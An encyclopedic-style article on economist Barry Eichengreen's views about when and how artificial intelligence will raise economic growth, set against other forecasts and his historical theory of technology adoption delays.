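# Barry Eichengreen on artificial intelligence and economic growth

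## The growth forecasts and Eichengreen's place among them

Barry Eichengreen is an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, who also writes newspaper commentary. He has degrees in history and economics from Yale and was a senior policy adviser at the International Monetary Fund in 1997–98, according to a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Most of his work concerns money, exchange rates and financial crises. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a side subject, which he has addressed in a few columns, papers and survey answers since 2014.

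Eichengreen expects AI to have large but delayed effects on the economy. In May 2023, in Diplomatic Courier's *Winners and Losers in the AI Arms Race*, he wrote that models such as ChatGPT will revolutionise the economy and added: "We just can't say when." He expects a delay because earlier technologies of comparable reach were slow to produce economic benefits.

Others have been willing to forecast when AI will raise economic growth and by how much. Their estimates range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of added growth a year to enough to double the economy every year. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree and partly because they are measuring different things.

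### Productivity, levels and growth rates

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly the growth in hours worked plus the growth in labour productivity. Labour productivity can rise because firms have bought more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth excludes that effect. It is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains, and economists often use it as a measure of technical progress. AI forecasts use all three measures, and a given improvement in technology usually adds least to TFP growth.

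Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies because they spread widely, kept improving and prompted further inventions. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI appears to have all three traits, though they found its effect on aggregate productivity small so far.

That combination has a precedent. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists have since called this gap between visible technical progress and weak measured growth the productivity paradox. It can arise because diffusion, the spread of a technology across firms, sectors and countries, takes time, and people can see the technology in use before it shows up in the national accounts. Bove (2026) applied Solow's remark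 to the American economy of 2026 in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*.

It also matters whether a forecast concerns the level of output or its growth rate. If AI makes the economy 7 percent larger and the gain arrives evenly over ten years, annual growth is about 0.7 percentage points faster for that decade and then returns to its old rate. Output stays 7 percent higher than it would have been. If growth instead rises by 0.7 points permanently, the result after ten years is the same, so economists could not distinguish the two cases from a decade of data. After fifty years, however, the permanent increase in growth leaves the economy about 40 percent larger than it would have been.

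Small differences in growth rates add up if they last. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), quoted the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who expects American labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5, not to the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley imagine. After ten years, an output of 100 becomes 116 at 1.5 percent, 128 at 2.5 percent and 259 at 10 percent. Output doubles in 47 years at the lowest rate, 28 years at the middle rate and a little over seven at the highest.

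### The first estimates, 2023–24

Much of the later argument starts from a forecast that two Goldman Sachs economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, made in March 2023. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a running table of such predictions, lists it as an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. The bank also expected generative AI to raise the level of world GDP by 7 percent over a decade, or about 0.7 points a year. The 1.5 points refer to annual labour productivity growth, so confusing the two figures would roughly double or halve the forecast. The table's next entry, a May 2023 forecast by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and two co-authors, is higher, at 2.8 points.

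Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who has since won the Nobel Prize, thought such numbers far too high. He set out his method in a May 2024 column for Project Syndicate. It rests on Hulten's theorem, which gives the economy-wide gain in TFP as the share of tasks that AI automates multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, in round numbers, if AI automated 5 percent of tasks and cut their cost by 14 percent, TFP would rise by 0.7 percent in total, which is about Acemoglu's own estimate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts his estimate at around 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year, which is low because he judged most of the exposed tasks to be of low value, not yet reliably automatable, or both.

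The theorem leaves little room to dispute the multiplication, so the disagreement is over the two inputs, the task share and the cost savings. Acemoglu considered only existing technologies and improvements to them because he thought little else could matter within ten years. That was reasonable in 2024, but AI systems have since improved so much that his task share now looks like the weakest part of the estimate. His point about cost savings holds up better, because it isn't always worthwhile to use AI for a task it can do.

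### The forecasts of 2026

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, in which Korinek, Jones and colleagues modelled the American economy as a large collection of tasks to examine what happens by 2030 as AI takes on more of them. They say that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
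| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with the no-AI path | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | – | 35% | 57% | about 120% |

Korinek and colleagues place the modest case slightly above Acemoglu's estimate and the substantial case near the Goldman Sachs forecast. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares the modest case to the internet, ranks the substantial case above the railroad, and has the economy doubling every 4.5 years in the extreme case. Some of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest case already understated what the data show.

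The fourth row of the table accounts for delays in adoption. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect by the share of occasions on which people actually use it for them. Korinek and colleagues put the second share at about 10 percent in mid-2026 and at 20, 40 or 60 percent by 2030, depending on the scenario. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but spread only as far as in the modest one, it would affect 10 percent of tasks instead of 30, which is less than in the substantial scenario. So a person can accept the most dramatic view of what AI will be able to do and still expect unremarkable growth this decade.

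The 15.4 percent growth rate describes one year in the middle of a transition and is not a forecast of permanent growth. The model stops in 2030. In it, extra research effort raises the long-run level of knowledge but not its long-run growth rate. Even by 2030, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity in every scenario, because much research still depends on physical work. More than one reviewer argued that the model understates how far AI could speed up technical progress, and Korinek and colleagues call their figure a likely lower bound.

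Several people in the AI industry expect growth close to the extreme case or well beyond it. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects their predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in the essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

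The economists Moll and Imas write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, and they concede that standard theory also permits an explosion in growth. In Solow's textbook model, adding machines to a fixed workforce raises output by less and less, because there are too few people to work with them. If machines can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears, and each new machine adds to the capacity to produce more.

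They object that double-digit growth needs five things to hold at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes, even as it becomes cheap. Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. And AI has to automate research, so that technological progress speeds up.

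The condition about spending is the least obvious of these, and history gives some reason to doubt that it will be met. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, points out in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that electricity generation is only about 2 percent of British GDP today and printing 0.5 percent. Both transformed the economy, but they became cheap and shrank to a small share of spending, so growth then depended on everything else. If AI makes legal drafting almost free, growth will depend more on work that AI has not made cheap, such as nursing and house-building.

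Moll and Imas therefore consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. They also think that 4 to 5 percent sounds smaller than it is, and suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. A country that doubles its wealth in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year. To become ten times as rich, it would have to grow by 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make it a hundred times as rich as today.

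Moll and Imas have bet money that American real GDP per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is a fair test of Aschenbrenner's numbers but a poor test of Amodei's, because a year of 12 percent growth would prove Amodei right and Moll and Imas could still win.

Most economists expect growth below even the 4 to 5 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Karger and colleagues report that the median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2.0 percent typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. The economists forecast this even though they gave, on average, a 47 percent chance to "moderate" progress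 by 2030, with AI completing coding jobs that take a person five days, and another 14 percent to "rapid" progress, with AI ahead of people at most mental and physical work.

When asked to assume the rapid case, the median economist forecast only 3.5 percent growth, with an 80 percent range for 2050 of 1 to 7 percent. That one extra percentage point would make American GDP in 2050 about $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. Some of the economists said they were cautious because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, which is close to Eichengreen's own reasoning.

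The survey closed before most of the advances of 2026, so its respondents might now put the chance of rapid progress higher. This would probably not change their growth forecasts much. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. An economist who became certain of the rapid scenario would, at the median, raise their growth forecast by one percentage point.

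Official forecasters have also begun to account for AI. The Congressional Budget Office first added an AI adjustment to its baseline for productivity in February 2026, according to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

### Which forecasts are "transformative"

There is no agreed threshold for calling growth "transformative." Korinek and colleagues use the word in their title but speak of transformative effects only in the extreme scenario. Karger and colleagues do not apply it to growth of 3.5 percent, because the United States has grown that fast before. Coyle notes that American growth reached around 5 percent in the late 1990s, with help from the internet, so even the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent is not far outside past experience. She compares the extreme scenario with China's long boom, though China averaged closer to 10 percent than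 15 and could grow by catching up with richer countries.

If "transformative" means growth at a rate no advanced economy has sustained, the extreme scenario and the predictions of Amodei, Aschenbrenner and Douglas qualify. The estimates of Acemoglu, Goldman Sachs and Furman do not, nor do the survey medians or the baseline of Moll and Imas.

An economist can give a low estimate without ruling out a larger outcome. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including Acemoglu, signed a statement that Brynjolfsson helped to organise. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the statement warned that AI could bring a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

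Eichengreen is hard to place on this scale because, as far as his published comments on AI show, he has not given a growth forecast of his own. There is none in the 2023 column or in Eichengreen (2026), *After the AI Bubble Bursts*, an October column about the debt behind data centres. His word "revolutionise" doesn't imply a particular growth rate. One extra percentage point of growth a year for fifty years would leave a country more than 60 percent richer than it would otherwise have been. Historians might well call that a revolution, though in any single year it would look like Furman's forecast. Eichengreen's position does rule out confidence about timing, and the double-digit predictions depend on a date.

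## Why Eichengreen expects a long delay

Eichengreen worked out his reasons for expecting a delay in 2014 and 2015, during a debate that had little to do with AI. Rich countries were recovering slowly from the financial crisis, and in late 2013 the former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers suggested that they might be suffering from secular (long-lasting) stagnation. In this theory, people want to save more than firms want to invest, which pushes down the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation). If that rate can't fall far enough to balance saving and investment, spending stays too low, and the economy grows slowly or produces less than it could.

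### Slow growth without a shortage of inventions

In *Secular stagnation*, a chapter in a book on the debate, Eichengreen (2014) called the term a Rorschach test for economists because they were using it for several different complaints. One was about technology. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University had argued that electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing did far more for productivity than anything from the dot-com boom, and that nothing as important was on the way.

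Eichengreen answered that pessimists had predicted a slowdown in invention for centuries and had been "consistently wrong". He thought people had only begun to exploit robotics and the human genome. He also expected intelligent machines to replace unskilled workers first and skilled workers eventually, which suggested to him a problem with income distribution rather than growth.

Invention could still slow down after two centuries of false alarms, so the pessimists' poor record doesn't refute Gordon. Eichengreen's other reply addresses Gordon's evidence, which was that American productivity had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than in the century before, except between 1995 and 2005. Eichengreen pointed out that the earlier century also had slow spells, notably when new networks were spreading and the economy had not yet adapted to them, as with electrification from the 1890s. He therefore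 advised against making too much of slow growth before 1995, when adaptation to computers and the internet was only beginning, or of slow growth in 2014.

He also doubted that a glut of savings was to blame, because global saving had stayed at 23 to 24 percent of world GDP for about fifteen years. He was more sympathetic to the view that the United States had neglected infrastructure, education and training. He worried that long unemployment after the recession had eroded people's skills, though he found the evidence inconclusive on whether the damage was permanent. He concluded that if the country did stagnate over the next decade or two, the stagnation would be "self-inflicted".

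A survey from early 2014 fits this view. The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of economists whether they agreed that future innovation would be too weak to sustain the past 150 years' growth rates over the next century. The center's *Innovation and Growth* shows that Eichengreen disagreed, with a confidence of 5 out of 10. Acemoglu, who later made one of the lowest forecasts for AI, also disagreed. Chicago Booth's *Will Future Innovation Help Us Live Long and Prosper?* reports that half the panel was uncertain.

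### Four explanations for stagnation

A year later, in a short conference paper, *Secular Stagnation*, Eichengreen (2015) compared four possible causes of low interest rates and slow growth with the long historical record.

The first was high saving in emerging economies. He found some upward trend in global saving over the past century and a temporary bulge when China was saving heavily in the 2000s, but little sign of a growing glut since 1980. American history also suggested that high saving might not last. The US investment rate rose from 16 percent in 1834–43 to 28 percent in 1899–1908, and the saving rate later fell back.

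Another possible cause was slower population growth. With fewer new workers to use them, new machines are less profitable, so firms buy fewer. Eichengreen objected that an ageing population also saves less, so the effects on saving and investment tend to cancel out. In earlier work with Molly Fifer, he had found the two effects to be about equal.

He favoured the explanation that the relative price of investment goods, such as computers, had fallen. If a firm that used to spend $10 million on equipment can now buy the same equipment for $6 million, it invests less unless the lower price makes enough extra projects worthwhile. The economy then has more savings than it can use. In the abstract of the working-paper version, Eichengreen wrote that this view has the most historical support. But he cautioned that the fall in prices might have begun around 1950 or around 1980, and that it could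 reverse.

That left Gordon's argument that firms lacked attractive things to invest in because new technology had become less productive. Eichengreen accepted Gordon's history but not his interpretation, and he introduced his own theory of technology to explain why. The theory takes up only about a page of the paper, and not every reader focused on it. The economist Brad DeLong, in Equitable Growth's *Is “Secular Stagnation” a Monetary-Financial Problem or a Fundamental-Technological Problem?*, read the paper as showing that all four explanations were thin. DeLong had already leaned towards blaming the financial system, and he now leaned slightly further that way.

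### Applicability and adaptation

Eichengreen distinguishes a new technology's range of applicability from its range of adaptation. The range of applicability is the number of sectors or activities in which people can use the technology productively. The range of adaptation is how much economic activity people must reorganise before the technology raises output and productivity. Applicability mostly affects how large the eventual gain will be, while adaptation mostly affects how long it takes to arrive.

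| | Steam engine | Electricity | Computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range of applicability | For many years, mainly textiles and railways | Many manufacturing industries, households and other uses within decades | Mainly finance, wholesale and retail trade, and computer manufacture |
| Range of adaptation | Small until the 1830s | Large: power lines, relocated businesses, redesigned factories | No separate verdict |
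| Effect on productivity | Immediate in textiles, limited across the economy | Slow growth from the 1890s to the 1920s, then a larger gain | Limited, with a visible acceleration in 1995–2005 |

Steam brought quick gains in textiles because mill owners could use it without anyone reorganising the rest of the economy. Its other early uses, such as pumping water out of coal mines, were also self-contained. But textiles and railways made up a fairly small part of output, so even a large improvement in them did little for the economy as a whole.

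Electricity was useful almost everywhere, but it took a long time to raise productivity. In his December 2015 column *What's holding back global productivity growth?*, Eichengreen retold the economic historian Paul David's account of why this happened in factories. Before electrification, a central steam engine drove a factory's machines through belts and pulleys, so owners had to arrange the machines around the engine. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could arrange machines and workers to suit the work. But they had to reorganise the factory to get that benefit, and production suffered in the meantime.

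Eichengreen describes this loss as a disruption of "technological complementarities". Machines, buildings and working habits that fit together may no longer do so when one of them changes. The internal combustion engine caused a similar disruption on a larger scale, because it needed roads and changed where people lived and worked.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the early years can be. In an economy with ten equal sectors and a total output of 100, one new technology raises output by 30 percent in a single sector and needs no reorganisation. Total output rises to 103 at once and stays there. A second technology raises output by 30 percent in all ten sectors, but only after a ten-year reorganisation that reduces output by 5 percent each year. Output is 95 for a decade and then 130. After five years the second technology looks like a failure, but once the decade is over, the extra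 output makes up for the earlier losses in less than two years.

The two ranges are related. Steam needed little adaptation partly because so few industries used it, and a technology that is useful everywhere will usually change more of the economy. LED bulbs are an exception, because they are useful in almost every building but fit the old sockets. Eichengreen's theory therefore implies late benefits only for widely useful technologies that need a lot of reorganisation.

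### What he inferred about the 2010s

Computers fit the scheme less well. Eichengreen first attributed their modest effect to their narrow applicability. He then said that the latest wave of technology was disrupting health care, education, industrial research and finance, and that productivity would accelerate once people had adapted. On that view, he wrote, slow growth was "a harbinger of better things to come".

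Productivity may grow slowly because a technology is useful in too few places, in which case there is little later growth to expect. It may also grow slowly because a technology is useful in so many places that people are still reorganising around it. The productivity figures can look the same in both cases. Eichengreen didn't choose between these explanations in the paper. He attributed the second, more hopeful view to "some observers" and wrote twice that he was not making a prediction.

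He leaned further towards the hopeful view in the column that December, even though global TFP growth had been about zero in 2014 for the third year running, down from 1 percent a year in 1996–2006. He wrote that many people would find Gordon's pessimism implausible, given the advances under way in fields including robotics and AI.

He also defended the adaptation story against an objection from Summers. Summers argued that firms should need extra workers while they reorganised, because they would be running the old system while building the new one. But the employment rate of men aged 25 to 54 was falling. Eichengreen replied that firms would need extra workers only if installing the new technology took a lot of labour compared with the jobs it disrupted.

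Eichengreen's example was electronic medical records, which he knew about because his wife was a doctor. Clinics were adopting systems and then abandoning them, and the systems of different hospitals could not communicate. Doctors saw fewer patients because they spent more time typing. Few people were developing the software, perhaps fewer than the number of medical professionals, including his wife, who had quit in frustration.

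The example shows that productivity and employment can fall together during a transition, which answers Summers in principle. But it isn't evidence that this was happening across the economy, and frustrated doctors can't account for much of a national decline in men's employment.

Eichengreen also studied productivity slumps statistically with Donghyun Park and Kwanho Shin. They looked for cases where a country's average TFP growth over five years fell by at least one percentage point, using data up to 2011 for countries with incomes above $4,000 per head. VoxEU's *Global productivity slump* reports such slumps in 77 countries, in four clusters between the early 1970s and the mid-2000s.

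One cluster of slumps came in the late 1980s and early 1990s, just before the productivity surge associated with information technology. This order fits the adaptation story, but two of the other clusters came before financial crises. Slumps were less common in countries with more schooling and stronger political systems, and more common in those with high investment. Tight global credit and high oil prices also made them more likely. The study did not measure how far firms had adapted to new technology, so it does little to test Eichengreen's theory, but it suggests that slumps can have quite different causes. The three economists noted that recoveries also occur, and wrote that "only time will tell" whether one was coming.

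### What productivity data can show

In *Two myths about automation*, Eichengreen (2017) argued that there was no evidence that either technological progress or job destruction was accelerating. He was responding to forecasts, reported in newspapers by December 2017, that automation would soon destroy large numbers of jobs. Total factor productivity (TFP), which he called the best summary measure of the pace of technical change, had been stagnating since 2005 in the United States and other advanced economies.

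Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as a remainder. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and that capital has a weight of one-third and labour two-thirds. Capital then accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1 point for TFP.

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is an average over the whole economy, so it reveals little about a technology that few firms have adopted. If a technology makes 2 percent of the economy 30 percent more efficient over ten years, TFP rises by 0.6 percent in total, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. That is too small to distinguish from the usual fluctuations. The figures also don't show how productive the technology would be if the rest of the economy adopted it.

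Stagnant TFP was therefore reasonable evidence against the idea that automation was already transforming the economy in 2017. It was poor evidence about what AI would do later because, according to Eichengreen's own theory, important technologies can coincide with weak productivity growth for decades. His description of TFP as the best measure of technical change is hard to reconcile with that theory, unless he meant change that had already reached most workplaces.

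Eichengreen says little about measurement error. In the 2015 paper he warns that the long historical series for investment-goods prices ignores improvements in quality, and he adds a post-war series that allows for them and shows a steeper fall in prices. He doesn't make the argument Brynjolfsson later made with the productivity J-curve, that official statistics miss the benefits of new technology. Byrne (2016) found that measurement problems were small relative to the American productivity slowdown.

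### Changing jobs

Eichengreen's other evidence in the 2017 column was that the mix of occupations had been changing more slowly since the 1980s. He took this from the economist Timothy Taylor, who had discussed a study by Robert Atkinson and John Wu in Conversable Economist's *Is Job Disruption Historically Low in the US Economy?* (2017). Atkinson and Wu's measure of how far employment shifted between occupations peaked at over 50 percent in the two decades from 1850 to 1870 and had fallen to around 10 percent in the most recent 15 years, according to ITIF's *US Labor Market Experiencing Unprecedented Calm* (2017).

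Later research supports the claim for the period he was describing. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) found that the years from 1990 to 2017 were less disruptive than any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. However, disruption seems to have increased soon after he wrote. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025), Deming says the data show considerable change from 2019 onward. His study with Ong and Summers also found that retail sales employment had fallen by 25 percent in a decade.

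Counts of occupations also miss changes in what people do under the same job title, which Eichengreen expected most. Jobs would be "transformed", he wrote, which "is not the same as threatened". Software could already find legal precedents more efficiently than a junior lawyer, but a client in a messy divorce still needed an attorney who understood her personality. Robots might help patients out of bed and later give physical therapy, while nurses' aides used their knowledge of patients' moods and needs to guide them.

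This view is milder than the one in the 2014 chapter, where he expected machines to replace skilled workers eventually. He gave a similarly mild answer to the Chicago panel in September 2017. The Kent Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* records that he disagreed, with a confidence of 6, that robots and AI were likely to increase long-term unemployment substantially. He commented that many jobs would still require "compassion, communication and intuition", but in the column three months later he conceded that machines were starting to do some of these things too.

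If jobs change rather than disappear, workers have to keep learning, and Eichengreen ended the column by arguing for lifelong training. German firms invest in their workers, he argued, partly because unions help run training schemes and workers have seats on company boards. American firms lack these pressures and treat workers as "disposable parts". He proposed tax credits for companies that pay for their employees' continuing education. He didn't present this as a way to speed up productivity growth, but under his theory it would have that effect, since a hospital can't gain much from a robot its staff don't know how to use.

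### How long the delay might be

The electricity example suggests a delay of about thirty years. Eichengreen's *Will the productivity revolution be postponed?* (May 2021) describes a shorter one. Advances from the 1910s, including Henry Ford's assembly line and better radio receivers, raised productivity growth somewhat in the 1920s but had their full effect only in the 1930s. During the Depression, firms used idle time to reorganise, the least capable firms went out of business, and new government roads made trucking more productive.

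In his Project Syndicate column *Will the Productivity Revolution Be Postponed?*, Eichengreen named AI as one of several scientific advances that were the best reason for optimism about productivity, and wrote that they would "most likely take years" to appear in the statistics. The summary above the column gives a longer delay, "perhaps by decades", but he gave no such figure for AI in the text. The two historical cases don't supply one either, because their delays differ in length and he didn't say which year to count from for AI.

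Eichengreen thought governments could shorten the delay by investing in broadband, as they had once invested in roads. But he thought they should not spend the gains before they arrived. President Biden had proposed $4.1 trillion of new spending, which Eichengreen thought the economy could absorb without overheating only if productivity growth picked up. He argued that the more someone worried about a delay, the more they should insist on paying for the plans with taxes.

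## What Eichengreen has said since ChatGPT

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Eichengreen's known comments on AI have been three columns, one of which mentions it only briefly, and his answers to one survey. These are a small part of his output, which included 201 commentaries for Project Syndicate by January 2025.

### Which countries would gain

Eichengreen began his May 2023 column *Winners and Losers in the AI Arms Race*, reprinted as *AI can create more economic winners than losers* (Eichengreen 2023), with a rule he credited to the financial journalist Jane Bryant Quinn: give people a forecast or a date, but never both. Following that rule, he forecast a revolution but gave no date.

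Taken alone, this is a statement of uncertainty, not a prediction of delay. Someone who thought the revolution might come within three years could have written it. Eichengreen gave no reasons in the column for expecting a slow payoff, and spent most of it discussing where the benefits would go.

The United States had an obvious head start. Its universities work closely with business, and its venture capital industry is well funded. Eichengreen noted that earlier general-purpose technologies had made the pioneering country more dominant, as steam did for Britain. Factory goods from Britain and elsewhere then ruined handicraft industries in China and India, where income per head stagnated and even fell.

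But he thought people could exaggerate the advantage of being first. Britain had lost its lead in income per head to the United States by the late 19th century, and Netscape, an early web browser, lost its lead to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. He compared China to Microsoft because both had a lot of money. China spent nearly as much as the United States on research and development, its leaders could raise that spending without opposition, and privacy concerns would not hold back its use of language models.

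Neither example is very strong. Netscape lost its lead to Microsoft, but both companies were American, so their rivalry doesn't show that a pioneering country can lose its lead. Britain did lose its lead, but only after several generations, which would be little comfort to a country that fell behind in AI for that long.

Eichengreen expected European regulation to slow the development and adoption of AI, but he also thought common rules could help developers. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over its handling of users' data, and the European Commission was proposing strict conditions on the use of AI in education, health care and personnel management. Developers working under the same rules would be more likely to produce compatible systems and could build on each other's work. Europe had adopted mobile phones faster than the United States partly because it agreed on a single network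 standard, while American companies used several incompatible ones.

The analogy works only for some rules. A network standard lets one company's phone connect to another's, so each user benefits from the others. A rule about when a hospital may use AI for diagnosis doesn't make two hospitals' systems compatible, although it may spare developers from satisfying many different national regulators.

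Developing countries had more to lose. Many had hoped to grow by exporting manufactured goods, and AI-controlled robots might take that work. India and the Philippines were relying on services instead, but AI might replace their programmers and call-centre staff. Either way, these countries would lose the advantage of cheap labour.

But Eichengreen also described ways AI could supply things that poor countries lack. In Kenya, the company Apollo Agriculture was using satellite images and machine learning to advise small farmers. In places without bank branches or loan officers, AI could judge whether borrowers were likely to repay, which would help people start businesses. He put most weight on education. Development depends above all on human capital, meaning people's skills and knowledge, and AI could give pupils individual lessons where teachers are scarce. He wrote that even "a bit of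 additional literacy and numeracy" could help a great deal.

Eichengreen stressed education most among AI's benefits for poor countries, but he didn't spell out that it would raise growth slowly, even if the lessons worked well. A six-year-old who began learning with an AI tutor in 2023 would probably not start work until the late 2030s, and such pupils would not make up most of the workforce until decades later.

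He concluded that there was no reason why AI should not create more winners than losers, as previous technologies had. This is a modest claim, because even when winners outnumber losers overall, large countries can spend generations among the losers, as they did in the history of steam he had just described.

### A payoff between 2033 and 2053

Eichengreen came closer to giving a date that year, when the University of Chicago's panel of economists, which had asked him about innovation in 2014, surveyed its members about AI. According to the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, they had to judge whether the use of AI "over the next ten years" would substantially raise the growth of real income per head in the United States and Western Europe "over the subsequent two decades".

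Eichengreen agreed, with a confidence of 5 out of 10. "Between 2033 and 2053? That seems about right," he said, citing the lag in adapting to earlier general-purpose technologies.

Here he does predict a delay, and he gives the reason he had developed in 2015. The dates, however, came from the question, which already separated the decade in which people would use AI from the two decades in which growth would respond. He had only to say whether that fitted the historical pattern. The window of ten to thirty years is also wide enough to cover both the three decades that electricity took and the roughly two decades he had described for the inventions of the 1910s.

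His answer doesn't show how large an effect he expected. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines "substantial" as large enough to make "a difference that matters for the behavior involved", which sets no numerical threshold. Eichengreen could have meant that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth from 2033 to 2053, which would make people about 10 percent richer at the end than they would otherwise have been. He could also have meant two points, which would make them nearly 50 percent richer.

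Of the 38 economists who answered, 18 agreed, 19 were uncertain and only William Nordhaus of Yale disagreed. Some of the uncertain economists seem to have been thinking of the next ten years, but the statement concerned growth after that. Eric Maskin of Harvard commented that AI would most likely raise growth very substantially in the end, but that this might take longer than ten years. That is close to what Eichengreen thought, and would have been a reason to agree with the statement. Steven Kaplan of Chicago Booth also said he was uncertain about the net effect in the next ten years.

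The panel also considered whether AI would have a substantially bigger impact on growth than the internet had over the previous two decades. Eichengreen was uncertain, again with a confidence of 5, and left no comment. In all, 25 of the 38 panelists were uncertain. His two answers are consistent, since AI could raise growth meaningfully and still do no more than the internet did. But they make it hard to read his word "revolutionise" as a forecast of something unprecedented.

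### Europe's productivity gap

In April 2024 Eichengreen returned to the subject in a Project Syndicate column, *Why Is Europe Losing the Productivity Race?* American output per hour had grown more than twice as fast as the eurozone's since 2004. It had risen by more than 6 percent since the start of the pandemic, while the eurozone's had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Eichengreen (2024) examined the popular explanations for the gap and found most of them inadequate.

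Eichengreen ruled out AI as an explanation for the previous four years because, he wrote, firms were "only just now beginning to explore" how language models could raise productivity. He repeated his argument that firms would first have to reorganise, and that productivity was likely to fall before it rose because some of their experiments would fail.

Eichengreen called this pattern the "productivity J-curve". Brynjolfsson uses the term for gaps in official statistics, whereas Eichengreen was describing a real loss of output.

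He was a little gloomier about European regulation than he had been a year earlier. He wrote that strict adherence to the EU's data-privacy rules and its proposed AI rules might slow the development of AI applications, and he no longer mentioned the benefits of a common standard. He was less inclined to blame trade unions for resisting new technology, because Germany has strong unions and some of the world's most robot-intensive factories.

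The argument about timing was sound for 2020 to 2024, when few firms had used generative AI for long enough to change how they worked. It also makes his view testable, because an early, large gain that economists could trace to AI would count against it.

### The late-2025 survey

The Chicago panel considered AI and growth again in late 2025, together with its European counterpart. This time the economists judged whether adoption of AI would substantially raise the growth of real income per head in the United States and Western Europe over the next ten years. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* reports that 4 percent of the American panel strongly agreed, 42 percent agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed, with each vote weighted by the economist's confidence. The European results were almost the same.

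The Clark Center lists Eichengreen as a member of the panel, without a comment, but no public record of how he voted has come to light. His answer would have been informative in a way that the 2023 one was not.

| | 2023 survey | Late-2025 survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When growth would rise | About 2033–2053 | About 2025–2035 |
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 46% | 46% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 47% |
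| Disagreed | 4% | 8% |
| Eichengreen | Agreed, confidence 5 | Unknown |

The two periods overlap by only about two years. An economist who expected the payoff between 2033 and 2053 could agree with the first statement and disagree with the second without changing their mind. So if Eichengreen disagreed in 2025, that would not show he had become more pessimistic. If he agreed, that would suggest he now expected a shorter delay.

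Acemoglu's answers show how this can happen. He was uncertain in 2023 and disagreed in 2025, commenting that the applications needed for substantial growth did not exist yet and that complex organisations would take time to adopt them. He may have become more doubtful about AI, or may have thought ten years was too soon.

The panel as a whole gave nearly the same answers to both questions, as the table shows with the 2023 votes also weighted by confidence. The economists may have come to expect a faster payoff, with as many now expecting growth by 2035 as had once expected it by 2053. Or many may have paid little attention to the dates, as Maskin's and Kaplan's comments suggest. The panel's membership had also partly changed between the surveys.

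The economists who agreed did not necessarily expect a boom either. Olivier Blanchard of the Peterson Institute, who was among them, thought AI was more likely than not to raise productivity growth by at least half a percentage point, well below the one-point increase that Furman expects.

### The debt behind the data centres

Eichengreen's most recent comments on AI are about finance. In his October 2026 column *After the AI Bubble Bursts*, he considered what would happen if the companies building data centres, and the AI firms renting them, earned less than investors expected. Despite the title, he discussed a bust only as a possibility and gave no probability or date for one.

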